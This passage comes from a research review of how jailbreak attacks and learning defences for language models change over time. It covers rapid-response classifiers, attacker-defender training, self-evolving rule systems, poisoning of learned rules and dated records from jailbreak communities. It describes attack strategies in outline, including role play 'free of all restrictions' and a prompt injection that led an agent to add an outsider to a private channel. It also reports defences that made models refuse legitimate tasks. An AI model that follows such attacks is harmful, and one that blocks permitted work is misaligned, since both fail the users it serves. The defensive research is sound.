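The queueing calculation gives a rough idea of how much training on combinations could still help. Suppose it cuts the rate at which attackers find working strategies by nine-tenths, from one a month to one every ten months, and that each strategy works for six months, until the next release. The chance that at least one works at any given time falls from 99.8% to 45%. Stopping each strategy after 18 days, without the extra training, would have the same effect. Doing both would lower the chance to about 6%. The nine-tenths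 figure is a guess, though, and the reduction would shrink as attackers discovered which combinations the training had missed.

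## Experiments in which the defence also learns

Published attack systems already store successful strategies and reuse them on new goals and models. Since 2024, researchers have also tested defences that learn from the attacks they face. These do much better than fixed defences in most tests, but only if someone notices the attacks, and learning creates some problems of its own.

### Learning from a single example

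Peng and colleagues proposed rapid response in November 2024 and wanted to know how few examples of a new attack a developer needs to block the whole family. They built a benchmark from six published kinds of jailbreak and showed the defender a handful of successful examples of each, sometimes only one. The defender then had to block attacks of the same kind with different harmful goals, and altered versions that used a new disguise or an extra trick. The protected models were GPT-4o and two small open models, each behind a classifier that screened inputs.

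One example is far too little data to train a classifier, so a second language model read the example, summarised its strategy, and wrote about 1,000 variants for other harmful goals. Many of the variants failed to reproduce the attack, and some contained no harmful request.

Peng and colleagues compared five ways to use the variants. In the first, a language model wrote search patterns to match them, much like SpamAssassin's rules. The second fine-tuned the classifier on them, and the third converted every prompt into a list of numbers and fitted a simpler classifier to those lists. The fourth showed the classifier the five most similar known attacks next to each new prompt. The fifth added a short reminder to the user's prompt, worded to neutralise similar attacks.

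Fine-tuning the classifier worked best. With one observed example of each kind of attack, it cut the attack success rate more than 240-fold on new attacks of the same kind and more than 15-fold on altered versions. Search patterns cut the rate more than 15-fold on unaltered attacks but lost much more of their effect on altered ones, as one would expect from a defence that matches an attack's wording instead of its strategy.

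Most of the benefit came from the variants. When the researchers filled the training set by repeating the observed example, attacks still succeeded 12% of the time, averaged over unaltered and altered versions. With the full set of variants, they succeeded about 1.3% of the time. Using a more capable model to write the variants also helped the fine-tuned classifier, though less consistently.

Needless refusals hardly rose, partly because the researchers set the classifier's threshold to keep the refusal rate where it had been. The test also slightly favoured the new classifier, because its harmless training prompts came from the same collection of real conversations as the harmless test prompts. The original classifier had probably never trained on that collection.

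The researchers had also chosen the altered attacks in advance, so no attacker had studied the updated classifier. The 15-fold cut shows how well the defence works against one guess at what attackers would do next.

### Someone has to notice the attack

The benchmark gives the defender a successful attack to start from. Peng and colleagues assume that a developer can recognise a harmful answer after the model has sent it, even if checking every answer beforehand would be too slow or expensive. The assumption is reasonable for much ordinary misuse, but all the results depend on it, because the defence needs at least one example to learn from.

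The assumption is weakest for private jailbreaks that attackers use only once. Peng and colleagues suggest paying outsiders to report jailbreaks, which works best if well-meaning people find most of them and use methods similar to those of malicious people. Attackers may also test a jailbreak on something petty, such as making the model swear, before using it for anything serious, which would give the developer some warning.

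The queueing calculation shows how much detection matters. Suppose attackers find one new strategy a month, defenders take 17 days to notice it, and the repair takes one more day. Attackers would have at least one working strategy 45% of the time. If the repair became instant, the figure would fall only to 43%. If defenders noticed in half the time and still needed a day for the repair, it would fall to 27%.

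### Training attacker and defender in turn

The attackers in the rapid-response benchmark never reacted to the new classifier. In *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models*, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained an attacking model and a defending model against each other, so each had to deal with what the other had just learned.

The attacker was an open reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, which started with strategies that GPT-4o had extracted from ten papers on jailbreaks. The defender was a version of Llama 3 that other researchers had hardened against jailbreaks. In the first half of each round, the defender stayed fixed while the attacker worked through 4,000 harmful goals, studied its failures, revised its strategies, and trained on its successes. In the second half, the attacker stayed fixed while the defender trained to refuse the attacks that had worked. The defender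 also trained on 20,000 ordinary conversations, to keep it useful, and on harmless requests that look dangerous, to discourage needless refusals.

After each half, Wang and colleagues tested the pair on 100 new goals. The attacker had eight attempts at each goal and needed only one to succeed.

| Defender | Attacker | Goals achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 55% |
| Original | After one round | 73% |
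| After one round | After one round | 4% |
| After one round | After two rounds | 9% |
| After two rounds | After two rounds | 7% |

Nearly all of the fall from 73% to 7% happened when the defender first trained on the attacker's successes. The next step is more informative, because the attacker had a whole round to recover from that training and brought the rate back only to 9%. The defender's second update then lowered the rate by two goals out of 100, which could easily be chance.

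The researchers also tested each version of the attacker on a second hardened model, which was built from the same Llama model but took no part in the contest. The attacker's success rate against this model rose from 39% to 57% and then to 60%. The attacker was still improving, which made the fixed model more vulnerable but not the updated one.

Different kinds of strategy succeeded in the two rounds. Fiction and role play made up about a quarter of the successful strategies against the original defender, more than any other category, but less than 5% against the updated one. The most common in the second round were technical, neutral-sounding language (24%) and indirect or hypothetical questions (22%). Similar strategies had already been common in the first round, so the attacker seems to have relied more on strategies it already had, though it also produced one that resembled a published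 multi-turn attack absent from the ten papers. These percentages are shares of the successes, which were far rarer in the second round.

Protection against attacks not used in training came more slowly. A published attack that neither model had trained on succeeded 100% of the time against the original defender, 96% after one round and 38% after two. The 100% figure comes from a strict rule-based check, but a language model used as a judge classified most of the same attempts as failures.

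The result also depends on how strong an attacker the defender trains against. When Wang and colleagues used an ordinary 7-billion-parameter chat model as the attacker, it achieved 8% of its goals after a round of training, while a reasoning model of the same size achieved 52%. A developer who had trained against the chat model would have thought the original defender nearly safe.

### Stored rules instead of retraining

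*Self-Evolving Defense*, from September 2026, leaves the model's parameters alone and gives it a growing set of written rules.

The system starts with no rules. When a request arrives, it finds the three stored rules most similar to the request and adds them, along with the more general rules that cover them, to the model's instructions. After the model has finished, a judge, which is a separate call to the same language model, reads the whole exchange, including any actions the model took. If the judge finds that the model did something harmful, it records what went wrong and points to the evidence. A further step turns that record into up to three rules, each describing when it applies, what signs to look for and how to respond. The system then merges duplicates and writes broader rules to cover groups of related ones.

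Under one rule from the tests, a model asked to play a character free of all restrictions should reject the role but still help with any harmless task in the request. The villagers could keep a similar notebook of rules. Once they discover the fraud over the hall roof, they might write, "If a collector mentions what the neighbours gave, ask the neighbours first." That rule would also catch the lifeboat appeal, and it would delay honest collectors by only a few minutes.

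An attacker that stores and reuses strategies succeeded on 98% of goals against DeepSeek V4 Flash, an open model, when the model had no defence. The rate fell to 42% when the model could look up records of past successful attacks, to 28% with rules written from those records, and to 18% when those rules were organised under broader ones. This supports the idea that defenders gain more from recognising a strategy than from remembering particular attacks.

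### How fixed guards compare

The researchers ran the same learning attacker, and a second attacker that adapts over several turns of conversation, against four fixed guards. Llama Guard 3 is a safeguard classifier, and SafeHarbor looks up safety rules in a memory prepared beforehand. DRIFT and GuardAgent mainly protect AI agents that use tools, so jailbreaks in conversation are not their speciality. These are the attack success rates:

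| Model and attacker | No defence | Llama Guard 3 | SafeHarbor | DRIFT | GuardAgent | Self-Evolving Defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, learning | 98.0% | 97.9% | 93.4% | 79.7% | 87.8% | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, multi-turn | 50.0% | 39.9% | 35.2% | 50.7% | 47.4% | 7.8% |
| GLM 5.2, learning | 30.3% | 29.3% | 23.1% | 27.8% | 38.4% | 7.1% |
| GLM 5.2, multi-turn | 15.6% | 14.9% | 10.1% | 13.1% | 15.9% | 8.5% |
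| Kimi K3, learning | 19.4% | 16.6% | 12.2% | 19.1% | 19.2% | 10.4% |
| Kimi K3, multi-turn | 28.1% | 15.6% | 13.9% | 20.8% | 20.9% | 10.5% |

On DeepSeek V4 Flash, the fixed guards barely slowed the learning attacker. Llama Guard 3 did work against plain harmful requests to the same model, cutting their success rate from 26% to 3%. But the learning attacker could try up to 50 times per goal and adjust after each failure. In a run of 100 goals, the attacker typically needed three tries against the undefended model and four against either Llama Guard 3 or SafeHarbor. Against the updating defence it reached only ten goals, and those typically took 11 or 12 tries.

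Self-Evolving Defense helped much less on Kimi K3, a newer open model that was harder to jailbreak from the start. The learning attacker succeeded 19.4% of the time with no defence, 12.2% against the best fixed guard and 10.4% against the updating one. The gap between the last two is about six goals in 320, too small to show that updating made any difference. Without any defence, Kimi K3 resisted the learning attacker about as well as DeepSeek V4 Flash did with the updating defence, so against this attacker, better training before release helped about as much as learning afterwards. It helped much less against the multi-turn attacker, which succeeded against undefended Kimi K3 28.1% of the time.

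Another test separated the effect of the stored rules from that of continued updating by stopping the system from writing new rules after the first 100 goals, while the multi-turn attacker kept probing GLM 5.2. Over the whole run, attacks succeeded 23.4% of the time with no defence, 13.4% with the frozen rules and 9.4% when the system kept learning. The rules learned from the first 100 goals therefore accounted for about 70% of the reduction. That suggests a good set of rules stays useful for a while, at least against an attacker whose methods don't change much. This was a single short run with one attacker, so it can't show how well the frozen rules would work after six months.

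Each new rule also requires a successful attack first. In the run of 100 goals, the attacker succeeded on the earliest ones, when the system had no rules. A developer can start the system with rules learned from known attacks, which helps against similar attacks.

The attackers were also easier to learn from than real ones would be. Attacks arrived one after another from the same source, and the judge read every exchange. In a commercial service, a new strategy might appear a few times among millions of ordinary conversations.

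### Needless refusals

A system that learns only from attacks does not learn to leave harmless requests alone. On a set of legitimate tasks for AI agents, DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 66.9% with no rules and 64.7% with a frozen set of 14 rules learned from attacks. The rules also raised its refusal rate from zero to 5.1%. When the system kept learning during the harmless tasks, the score fell to 63.1%. Some of those tasks had steps that look criminal out of context, such as paying a private investigator through a hidden website. The judge marked them as harmful, and the resulting rules blocked similar tasks.

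*MEMBRANE* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tries to prevent needless refusals by storing every attack together with a similar but harmless request, so that each entry describes both what to block and what to allow. When the researchers removed this pairing from the learning process, needless refusals rose from 3.5% to 15.3% in conversations and from 6.3% to 26.2% on agent tasks.

They then measured what continued learning adds. They prepared the memory with five kinds of attack, kept back a sixth, and sent it in a stream mixed equally with harmless requests. The system had to decide on each request before it could learn from it. They repeated this for all six kinds, in conversations and on agent tasks. The averages over the six kinds of attack were:

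| | Attack success, fixed memory | Attack success, learning | Harmless refused, fixed memory | Harmless refused, learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 23% | 13% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Agent tasks | 44% | 20% | 6% | 14% |

Choi and colleagues combined both kinds of error into one score, which improved clearly in 11 of the 12 streams. Needless refusals also rose in 11 of the 12. The trade-off looks good in conversations. On agent tasks, learning halved the attacks that got through but doubled the needless refusals, which would be a bad trade-off in a service where attacks are rare. If 100 of 10,000 requests were attacks, a defence with those rates would stop about 24 more attacks and refuse over 700 more harmless requests. The real increase in refusals would be much smaller, because the researchers chose harmless requests that resembled the attacks, and few ordinary requests do.

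In the experiment, the researchers supplied the harmless partner for each attack in the stream. A deployed system would have to write its own, and a badly chosen partner could either lead the system to allow an attack or fail to protect honest users.

### Forgetting

When a developer trains a model on new attacks, the changes to its parameters can damage what it learned from earlier attacks, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. To deal with this, Wang and colleagues started each round from the original defender and trained it on all the successful attacks collected so far. The drawback is that the training set grows with every round. Dalvi and colleagues didn't try this with their spam filter.

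Wang and colleagues stopped after two rounds and warn that more rounds might still cause forgetting. The defender may have lost some other abilities. Its average over 11 tests of knowledge and skill stayed at about 56%, but its score fell from 75% to 68% on school mathematics problems and from 60% to 54% on following instructions. Improvements elsewhere, mostly in one of two programming tests and in recognising hate speech, offset these losses in the average. None of the 11 tests measures how often the model refuses harmless requests.

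Written rules avoid this kind of forgetting, because adding one doesn't erase another. They can still fail if the system doesn't find the right rule when it needs it. *Self-Evolving Defense* lists this as one of the main reasons that attacks, especially new ones, still succeed. In other cases the model was given the right rule and did the harmful thing anyway. The rule sets in these tests were also small, with 12 to 40 rules each. After a few years of attacks, a commercial system might have thousands, and choosing the right three for each request would be much harder.

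### Errors by the judge

All these systems need a judge to decide which attacks succeeded. If the judge wrongly reports a success, the defence learns to refuse something harmless.

Judge errors had little effect in the conversation tests by Choi and colleagues. When they replaced the judge's verdicts with the correct answers, the combined score changed by at most 1.6 points out of 100 for any kind of attack. This may be partly because every attack was paired with a harmless counterpart, which limited how far a wrong verdict could spread.

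Noor and Jiang (2026), in *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents*, also found that when Self-Evolving Defense ran with its own judge, the judge sometimes marked ordinary but sensitive work as harmful, such as adding a colleague to a group or summarising a restricted channel for someone entitled to read it. The system then wrote rules against that work, with no attacker involved. They didn't measure how often this happens.

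Noor and Jiang also report that the published code for one of the original tests used the benchmark's correct answers, instead of the judge, to decide what to store. In that test, Self-Evolving Defense cut the attack success rate for prompt injection from 49% to 0.4%. A company would not have those answers, so attacks may succeed more often in practice. The jailbreak results in the table come from different tests.

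Judging also costs money, because the judge has to read roughly as much text as the exchange contains. A company that used it on every conversation would pay for a second reading of each one. In one set of tests with a coding agent, the judge read 1,424 completed tasks and found harm in 96 of them, and the system ended up with 23 rules. Using the rules took little computing and even saved some, because the model refused harmful tasks early instead of carrying them out.

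### Attackers who poison the lessons

A defence that learns from attacks gives attackers some control over what it learns. A rival who wants the lifeboat charity's collections to fail could try an obvious lifeboat fraud on the residents and let them catch him. He gets what he wants if the residents, believing it makes them safer, write *give nothing to lifeboat collectors* in their notebook.

Noor and Jiang tested Self-Evolving Defense in a similar way. They used a prompt injection that told an AI agent to add an outsider to a private channel. The agent obeyed, and the judge correctly reported harm, but the resulting rule was often too broad and treated adding people as dangerous in itself. Over ten runs, the agent's success on legitimate requests to add or invite people fell from 50 out of 50 to 18 out of 50 (36%). In a second set of ten runs, the success rate after the attack was 52%. Success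 fell in every run of both sets.

The defence still blocked all 60 repetitions of the original attack, and the agent still did unrelated work perfectly. A developer who tracked only the attack success rate would have seen nothing wrong. Later harmless use brought the agent's success rate on the affected requests back to 60–65%, but the system never deleted the bad rule.

Noor and Jiang also tried five more direct attacks to poison the learning process, including false evidence for the judge and a flood of extra entries to bury a useful rule, but none worked. The attack that succeeded depends on the agent following the hidden instruction. Two open models did, but Kimi K3, GLM 5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did not, so with those three the system had no harmful episode to learn from. Good training before release therefore also protects what the defence learns later.

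Choi and colleagues also tested poisoning in their own system and found, as in the previous system, that it mostly made the defence refuse too much. At a poisoning rate of 20%, attack success rose only from 2.1% to 2.5%, while needless refusals rose from 10.8% to 15.4%. An attacker who could write directly into the memory raised needless refusals to 32.1%. A retrained classifier may be more vulnerable to poisoning. In *Rapid Poison*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) found that an attacker who controlled 1% of the training data could make a rapid-response classifier block up to 100% of a chosen kind of harmless input or miss up to 96% of harmful inputs. They disclosed the flaw to affected developers before publishing.

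Noor and Jiang tried two repairs for overly broad rules. The first borrowed the idea of pairing each attack with a harmless example. The second tested each new rule on eight automatically written legitimate requests and narrowed the rule if it blocked them. On one model, the repairs raised the success rate on legitimate requests from 52% to 82% and 88% respectively. On another, they raised it from 44% to 72% and 60%. Neither repair fully restored the success rate, because the agent sometimes refused a legitimate request even when the rule clearly allowed it.

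Choi and colleagues removed the effect of direct tampering by giving unvetted entries a tenth of the normal weight. This slows the defence, because genuine lessons also count for little until someone approves them. If attackers find one strategy a month and defenders would otherwise stop each within a day, three days of vetting would raise the share of time that at least one strategy works from 3% to about 12%. An automatic check like the one Noor and Jiang used would be much faster but would let some bad rules through.

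## Dated records from jailbreak communities

In those experiments, programs or researchers acted as the attackers. Real users have been posting jailbreaks online since soon after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and most of their posts are dated. The dates give a rough idea of how often new jailbreaks appeared, how long people kept sharing them, and how soon a defender could have known about them.

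### One year of posts

In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) made the first large study of this kind. They collected 15,140 prompts shared between December 2022 and December 2023 on Reddit, on six Discord servers (chat groups that people join by invitation), on three prompt-sharing websites and in two existing datasets. Users of these platforms had marked 1,405 of them as jailbreaks.

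Of the 803 accounts that shared a jailbreak, 632 did so only once. But the owners of 28 accounts kept refining and sharing jailbreaks for more than 100 days, sharing an average of nine each. The most prolific user posted 36 jailbreaks on three Discord servers over 250 days, discussed strategy with other users, and quickly moved from attacking GPT-3.5 to attacking GPT-4 and Google's Bard.

Shen and colleagues then grouped jailbreaks with similar wording into 131 clusters, which they call "communities", though each is a set of prompts and not a group of people. About 90% of the clusters had fewer than nine prompts, and on average two accounts shared each of these small clusters over 42 days. The 11 larger clusters averaged 24 accounts and 208 days. The larger clusters may have lasted longer because their prompts worked, but a cluster that people share for longer also has more time to grow.

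Eight of those 11 first appeared between 8 January and 11 March 2023, and none after August. New jailbreaks therefore seem to have come in a burst while ChatGPT was new, which doesn't fit the constant rate in the queueing calculation. Clusters that appeared later had less time to reach nine prompts, so the real slowdown may have been smaller.

Jailbreaks usually appeared first on Reddit or Discord and reached the websites 23 days later on average. A defender who watches only the websites therefore responds that much later. Suppose one new strategy appears each month and the defender blocks it a day after seeing it. At least one strategy works 3% of the time if the defender sees each one immediately, and 55% of the time if the defender sees each one 23 days late.

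Some delays were deliberate. One cluster that began on Discord took 109 days to reach the websites and 142 days to reach Reddit. Shen and colleagues found comments in which users asked each other not to post the prompts publicly, to avoid detection. Unlike the attacker in the formal model, who hoards a jailbreak by leaving it unused, these users could keep using theirs.

From September 2023, the websites supplied more than 75% of new jailbreaks. Labelling may partly explain that shift. When Piet and colleagues checked the same collection, they kept only about a third of the prompts marked as jailbreaks. They dropped over 1,000 role-play scenarios written to get explicit content, all from one website, because nobody could reuse them for other harmful requests.

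### How long the prompts worked

People may go on sharing a prompt long after it has stopped working. Shen and colleagues therefore tested five prompts from each of the 11 large clusters on three dated versions of GPT-3.5, using 390 questions that OpenAI's policy didn't allow the model to answer. These are the shares of questions it answered:

| Version of GPT-3.5 | No jailbreak | Average jailbreak | Best jailbreak |
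|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2023 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% |
| 13 June 2023 | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% |
| 6 November 2023 | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% |

The first column is high because the questions included legal advice and political lobbying, which the model often helped with anyway. On illegal activity, the March version answered 5% of questions without a jailbreak and 52% with an average one.

The June version was hardly any better than the March one at resisting these prompts, but the November version stopped most of them. If a typical prompt from January stopped working between June and November, it lasted five to ten months. Counting only the 11 large clusters, attackers found about one new jailbreak a month. At that rate, if each lasted five months, at least one would work about 99% of the time. The estimate is crude because a cluster is a group of similar wordings and two clusters may share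 a strategy, but it is close to the invented example of a model that nobody repairs between releases.

The November repair seems to have blocked prompts based on their wording. When the researchers put a harmless sum, 1 + 1, into old jailbreaks that no longer worked, the model refused to answer it too. Small changes to 5% of the words raised the best prompt's success rate from 47.7% to 77.8%, and changes to 10% raised it to 85.7%. Attackers typically needed fewer than ten tries to beat the unaltered prompt's success rate. Three prompts from the smaller clusters still worked more than 80% of the time without changes.

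### Whether attacks are getting more sophisticated

Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025), in *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, doubt that jailbreaking is an escalating arms race. They sampled from over two million real conversations with chat models and measured complexity in several ways, including variety of vocabulary, readability and how predictable the text was. Jailbreaks were barely more complex than ordinary conversations, even in data from hacking events. In the only dataset with dates spanning a long period, the complexity of users' messages stayed level, while the model's answers became less toxic in June 2023 and mostly stayed that way. Creo and colleagues conclude that attackers are constrained by the limits of human ingenuity while defences keep improving.

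Their definition of a jailbreak weakens this conclusion. They count a jailbreak as successful if an automatic scorer rates both the user's messages and the model's answers as toxic. This includes an exchange of insults but excludes a polite request for help with a weapon. The June improvement also doesn't show up in Shen and colleagues' tests, where jailbreaks worked almost as well on the June version as on the March one.

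A new strategy doesn't have to be complicated. Putting a request in the past tense was enough to jailbreak GPT-4o in 2024. Shen and colleagues found that jailbreak prompts got longer over 2023, with peaks in the three months when OpenAI released new versions of ChatGPT, but longer prompts weren't reliably more successful. Together, the two studies suggest that attackers kept changing their prompts without needing to make them much cleverer.

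### A detector that nobody updates

Piet and colleagues built JailbreaksOverTime to measure how quickly a jailbreak detector goes out of date. The dataset contains 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts from February to December 2023. The harmless prompts came from real conversations with a chatbot. About 900 of the jailbreaks came from Shen and colleagues' collection, and about 3,000 from JailbreakChat, a website run by Alex Albert where visitors could add jailbreaks and vote on how well they worked (Fortune, 2023).

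Votes show which jailbreaks people liked, but not how often anyone used them. Piet and colleagues estimated use by imagining two kinds of attacker. Novices pick a jailbreak with a probability proportional to its net votes (votes up minus votes down). Experienced users follow trends, so they pick in proportion to how fast its net votes are rising. The researchers drew ten jailbreaks for each day, with an even chance that each draw followed the novice or the experienced pattern. With invented numbers, one day might look like this:

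| Jailbreak | Net votes | Votes gained that day | Novice's choice | Experienced user's choice | Share of the day's sample, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old favourite | 60 | 0 | 60% | 0% | 30% |
| Steady | 30 | 2 | 30% | 20% | 25% |
| Newcomer | 10 | 8 | 10% | 80% | 45% |

They then attached a different harmful request to each jailbreak in the sample.

A detector trained on the first month of data and never updated missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. Android malware detectors got worse much faster, but repeated exploits made the jailbreak test easier. The 3,000 jailbreaks from the website contain only 76 different exploits, so a popular one from the first month can turn up again in the tenth. The detector probably missed more than 5.5% of the jailbreaks that used new exploits.

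The dates are also later than when the jailbreaks first appeared. Piet and colleagues treat a jailbreak as new on the day its net votes peaked and ignore the time before that, when its inventor may already have been using it for weeks.

### A detector that learns from its own labels

People could label every new prompt so that the developer could retrain the detector each week, but that would be far too expensive. Piet and colleagues tried self-training instead, in which the detector supplies the labels:

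1. People label the prompts from the first month as jailbreaks or harmless, and the developer trains the detector on them.
2. Over the following week, the detector labels each new prompt.
3. The developer adds these prompts to the training data and treats the detector's labels as correct.
4. The developer retrains the detector on all the data so far, uses it for the next week, and returns to step 2.

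A detector can learn from its own classifications if attackers keep some features it recognises while changing others. Suppose villagers know a fraudster as a man in a green coat who collects for the hall roof. If he returns in the green coat to collect for a lifeboat, they recognise the coat and note the lifeboat as another sign of him. When he later collects for the lifeboat in a blue coat, they catch him again, although nothing about him matches the original description. If he had changed his coat and his cause at the same time, they would have taken him for an honest man and noted blue coats and lifeboats as signs of honesty.

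The jailbreaks of 2023 changed slowly enough for self-training to work. With the false positive rate held at 0.1%, weekly self-training cut the share of missed jailbreaks from about 4% to 0.3%, the same result as retraining each week on human labels for every prompt. Retraining once a month worked equally well in the final month of data.

The results were much worse when people had labelled only one week of data at the start. These are the shares of jailbreaks missed at a false positive rate of 0.3%:

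| Data labelled by people at the start | Retraining | Never retrained | Retrained on its own labels | Retrained on human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | Weekly | 3.1% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| One week | Weekly | 4.5% | 2.7% | 0.2% |
| One week | Monthly | 4.5% | 4.4% | 0.2% |
| One week | Every two months | 4.5% | 4.5% | 0.4% |

A detector that starts with too few examples makes more mistakes, and self-training then repeats them. If the developer also waits too long between updates, the attacks change too much for self-training to help. DroidEvolver, the malware detector that learned from its own classifications, had similar problems.

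Piet and colleagues also tried to reduce computation by retraining the detector only on the half of the prompts it was least certain about. At a false positive rate of 1%, it then missed 2.2% of jailbreaks, compared with 0.2% when retrained on all the prompts and 2.0% when never retrained. Malware researchers had good results from choosing the least certain cases, but they had people label them, and a detector's own labels are least reliable in those cases.

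### Looking for wholly new attacks

A self-trained detector can't learn from a jailbreak that it confidently labels as harmless. Piet and colleagues therefore built a second system, the active monitor, which judges a prompt by its effects. It needs no training on jailbreaks and works in three stages.

First, an automatic filter looks for harmful answers from the model, and the monitor ignores conversations without them. Next, a language model splits the user's prompt into the exploit and the payload (the harmful request). The monitor then combines the exploit with ten other harmful requests, each for a different kind of harm, and sends them to a small test model. If the answers contain at least five kinds of harm, the monitor reports a universal jailbreak. A prompt that happened to get one harmful answer usually fails this test, because its exploit doesn't work with other requests.

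On the main dataset, the monitor missed 4.1% of the jailbreaks that had produced harmful answers, with a false positive rate of 1%. It missed 18.5% of all jailbreak attempts, including failed ones, which are less urgent. Some of its false alarms came from harmless prompts with words such as "wound" or "abuse".

The monitor was more useful against attacks unlike any in the dataset. Piet and colleagues used two programs that automatically search for text to add to a harmful request. Among the attacks that got a harmful answer, the monitor caught 51% from one program and 79% from the other, while the self-trained detector caught 10% and 14%. The monitor missed about half of the first program's attacks mainly because it had trouble separating the exploit from the payload when part of the prompt was gibberish.

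Using both systems on the main dataset raised the share of jailbreaks caught from 99.8% to 99.9%, while the false positive rate rose from 1% to 1.1%. If one prompt in 100 were an attack, there would be about 100 extra false alarms for each extra attack caught. Piet and colleagues suggest that the monitor may be better suited to alerting human analysts than to retraining the detector automatically. The analysts could then add a confirmed new jailbreak to the detector's training data, providing the first example that rapid response needs.

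### Attackers who study the detector

Piet and colleagues assume that attackers don't know about the detector or don't adapt to it. The people who posted on JailbreakChat were trying to beat ChatGPT, and no version of the detector blocked them. The study therefore has the same weakness as Hotmail's tests on stored mail.

An attacker who did adapt could make self-training harmful. Once a prompt got past the detector, the developer would add it to the training data as a harmless example, and the next version would be more likely to let similar prompts through. The attacker could do this with just an account, without access to the training data. The attacker could also change prompts abruptly, while the gradual change in the 2023 data helps the defender.

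The study also covers only human-written jailbreaks that work in a single message and suit many harmful requests. Piet and colleagues chose these because they take little effort to use and are easy to share. They acknowledge that attacks spread over several messages, or written for one purpose, may change in a different way. The study is therefore good evidence that a developer can, with little effort, keep up with people who copy popular jailbreaks, but much weaker evidence about the people who invent them.

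### The communities in 2025 and 2026

Reddit's main jailbreaking forum, r/ChatGPTJailbreak, had about 13,000 members when Shen and colleagues studied it. It had over 229,000 when Reddit banned it in December 2025 (PiunikaWeb, 2025). Reddit acted under its "don't break the site" rule, according to WIRED's *Google's and OpenAI's Chatbots Can Strip Women in Photos Down to Bikinis*. The forum's users had been trading ways to make Google's Gemini alter the clothes in people's photos (The Star, 2025). Around the same time, the social network X added a ban on jailbreaking to its terms of service, effective 15 January 2026.

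Many of the displaced users moved to Discord, PiunikaWeb reports. In 2023, jailbreaks that began on Discord took longer to reach other platforms, and some users there were already trying to keep them quiet. A ban may mean fewer casual users find a jailbreak, but it may also make defenders' work harder by delaying when developers first see it.

Discord had become an important source even before the ban. In *PrompTrend*, Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues (2025) collected 198 attacks from online communities between January and May 2025. Of these, 43% came from Discord and 31% from Reddit. The researchers tried 71 rewordings of each attack on nine commercial models. About 2% of the attempts succeeded, ranging from 0.6% on GPT-4.5 to 4.1% on Claude 4 Sonnet. These figures are approximate because some of the paper's counts are hard to reconcile. Most rewordings failed, so the average also reveals little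 about the best one, which an attacker would use.

Gasmi and colleagues designed their system to retest each attack after 7, 30, 90 and 180 days, which would directly measure how long attacks keep working. They had not yet run these retests when they published, so their results cover only one point in time. The largest public collection, JailbreakDB (described in *SoK*, 2025), combines 445,752 jailbreak prompts from 48 sources, but none of its five columns records a date.

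*BrowseSafe++* (2026) provides a newer dated record, this one of prompt injection. It classifies attacks collected in real use between September 2025 and September 2026 by type, location on the web page and goal. The record included 481 combinations of these three by the end of 2025, and the first three quarters of 2026 added 42, 72 and 19 more. Collecting more attacks doesn't fully explain the increase. A new combination can consist entirely of familiar parts, so the record is consistent with the argument in *Adversarial Déjà Vu* that attackers mostly recombine old skills. It also shows that attackers were still using new combinations after a year.

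### Jailbreaks for sale

Some people sell access to jailbroken or unrestricted models. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) cites a 2023 study that found 212 such services, all of which depended on eight underlying services. If that is still typical, defenders might disrupt more sellers by acting against the few suppliers than by blocking each seller's prompts. Spam researchers had hoped for a similar effect from acting against banks.

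The market looks small beside the rest of online crime. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) gathered 16,106 listings from three criminal forums, but only 32 concerned uncensored models, which answer harmful requests without a jailbreak. Twenty of the 32 advertised finished products such as WormGPT. In most of the others, skilled users explained how to build such a tool at home. The search used a list of known model names, so it would have missed products built on other models.

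Hughes and colleagues had access to more than 100 million posts from criminal forums and chat channels, covering over 15 years. They found a lot of interest in AI but little disruption. Criminals mostly used ordinary commercial products, and beginners found ready-made scripts more useful than AI coding tools. They also found encouraging signs that models' safeguards were limiting new kinds of harm. The researchers are sceptical of reports by security companies, which have an incentive to present a few experiments as a major trend. Their study doesn't cover governments or serious organised crime, the groups most able to develop attacks and keep them private.

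### What people keep to themselves

Well-known jailbreakers have often had reason to publish. Albert ran a public website and a newsletter with several thousand followers, and a striking jailbreak can also bring a security company publicity. In July 2026, researchers at the company Mindgard showed journalists a simple prompt that produced graphic sexual and violent images. It worked first on ChatGPT and also on Grok, the model from Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, according to Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026). A fix by one company therefore doesn't protect another company's users, although both companies can learn about the attack from news reports.

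Others announce that they have jailbreaks without releasing them. When someone else's jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 made headlines in 2026, 0DIN claimed that it already had 11. Outsiders can't easily check such claims, and the people who make them may gain customers or reputation. Still, the claims are a reminder that the number of public jailbreaks is a minimum, since people who withhold jailbreaks and want no publicity don't appear in any count.

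Even a few private jailbreaks could matter more than all the public ones. Suppose people post one new jailbreak a month and the developer blocks each within a day. At least one public jailbreak then works about 3% of the time. If there is also one private jailbreak a year that nobody notices and that works for six months, at least one jailbreak works about 41% of the time, but the public record is the same.

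## Deployed models: expert testing and the repair of Claude Fable 5

Testers can measure how hard a model is to break, though nobody can count the jailbreaks that people keep secret. If a skilled person needs months to find a jailbreak, few attackers will have a secret one. Government bodies, non-profit groups and developers have tested many deployed models this way. The repair of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 was also public enough that most of its steps can be dated.

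### How long experts need

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has studied more than 30 leading AI systems since late 2023. To test safeguards, its experts act as attackers and time how long they take to find a universal jailbreak that gets answers nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

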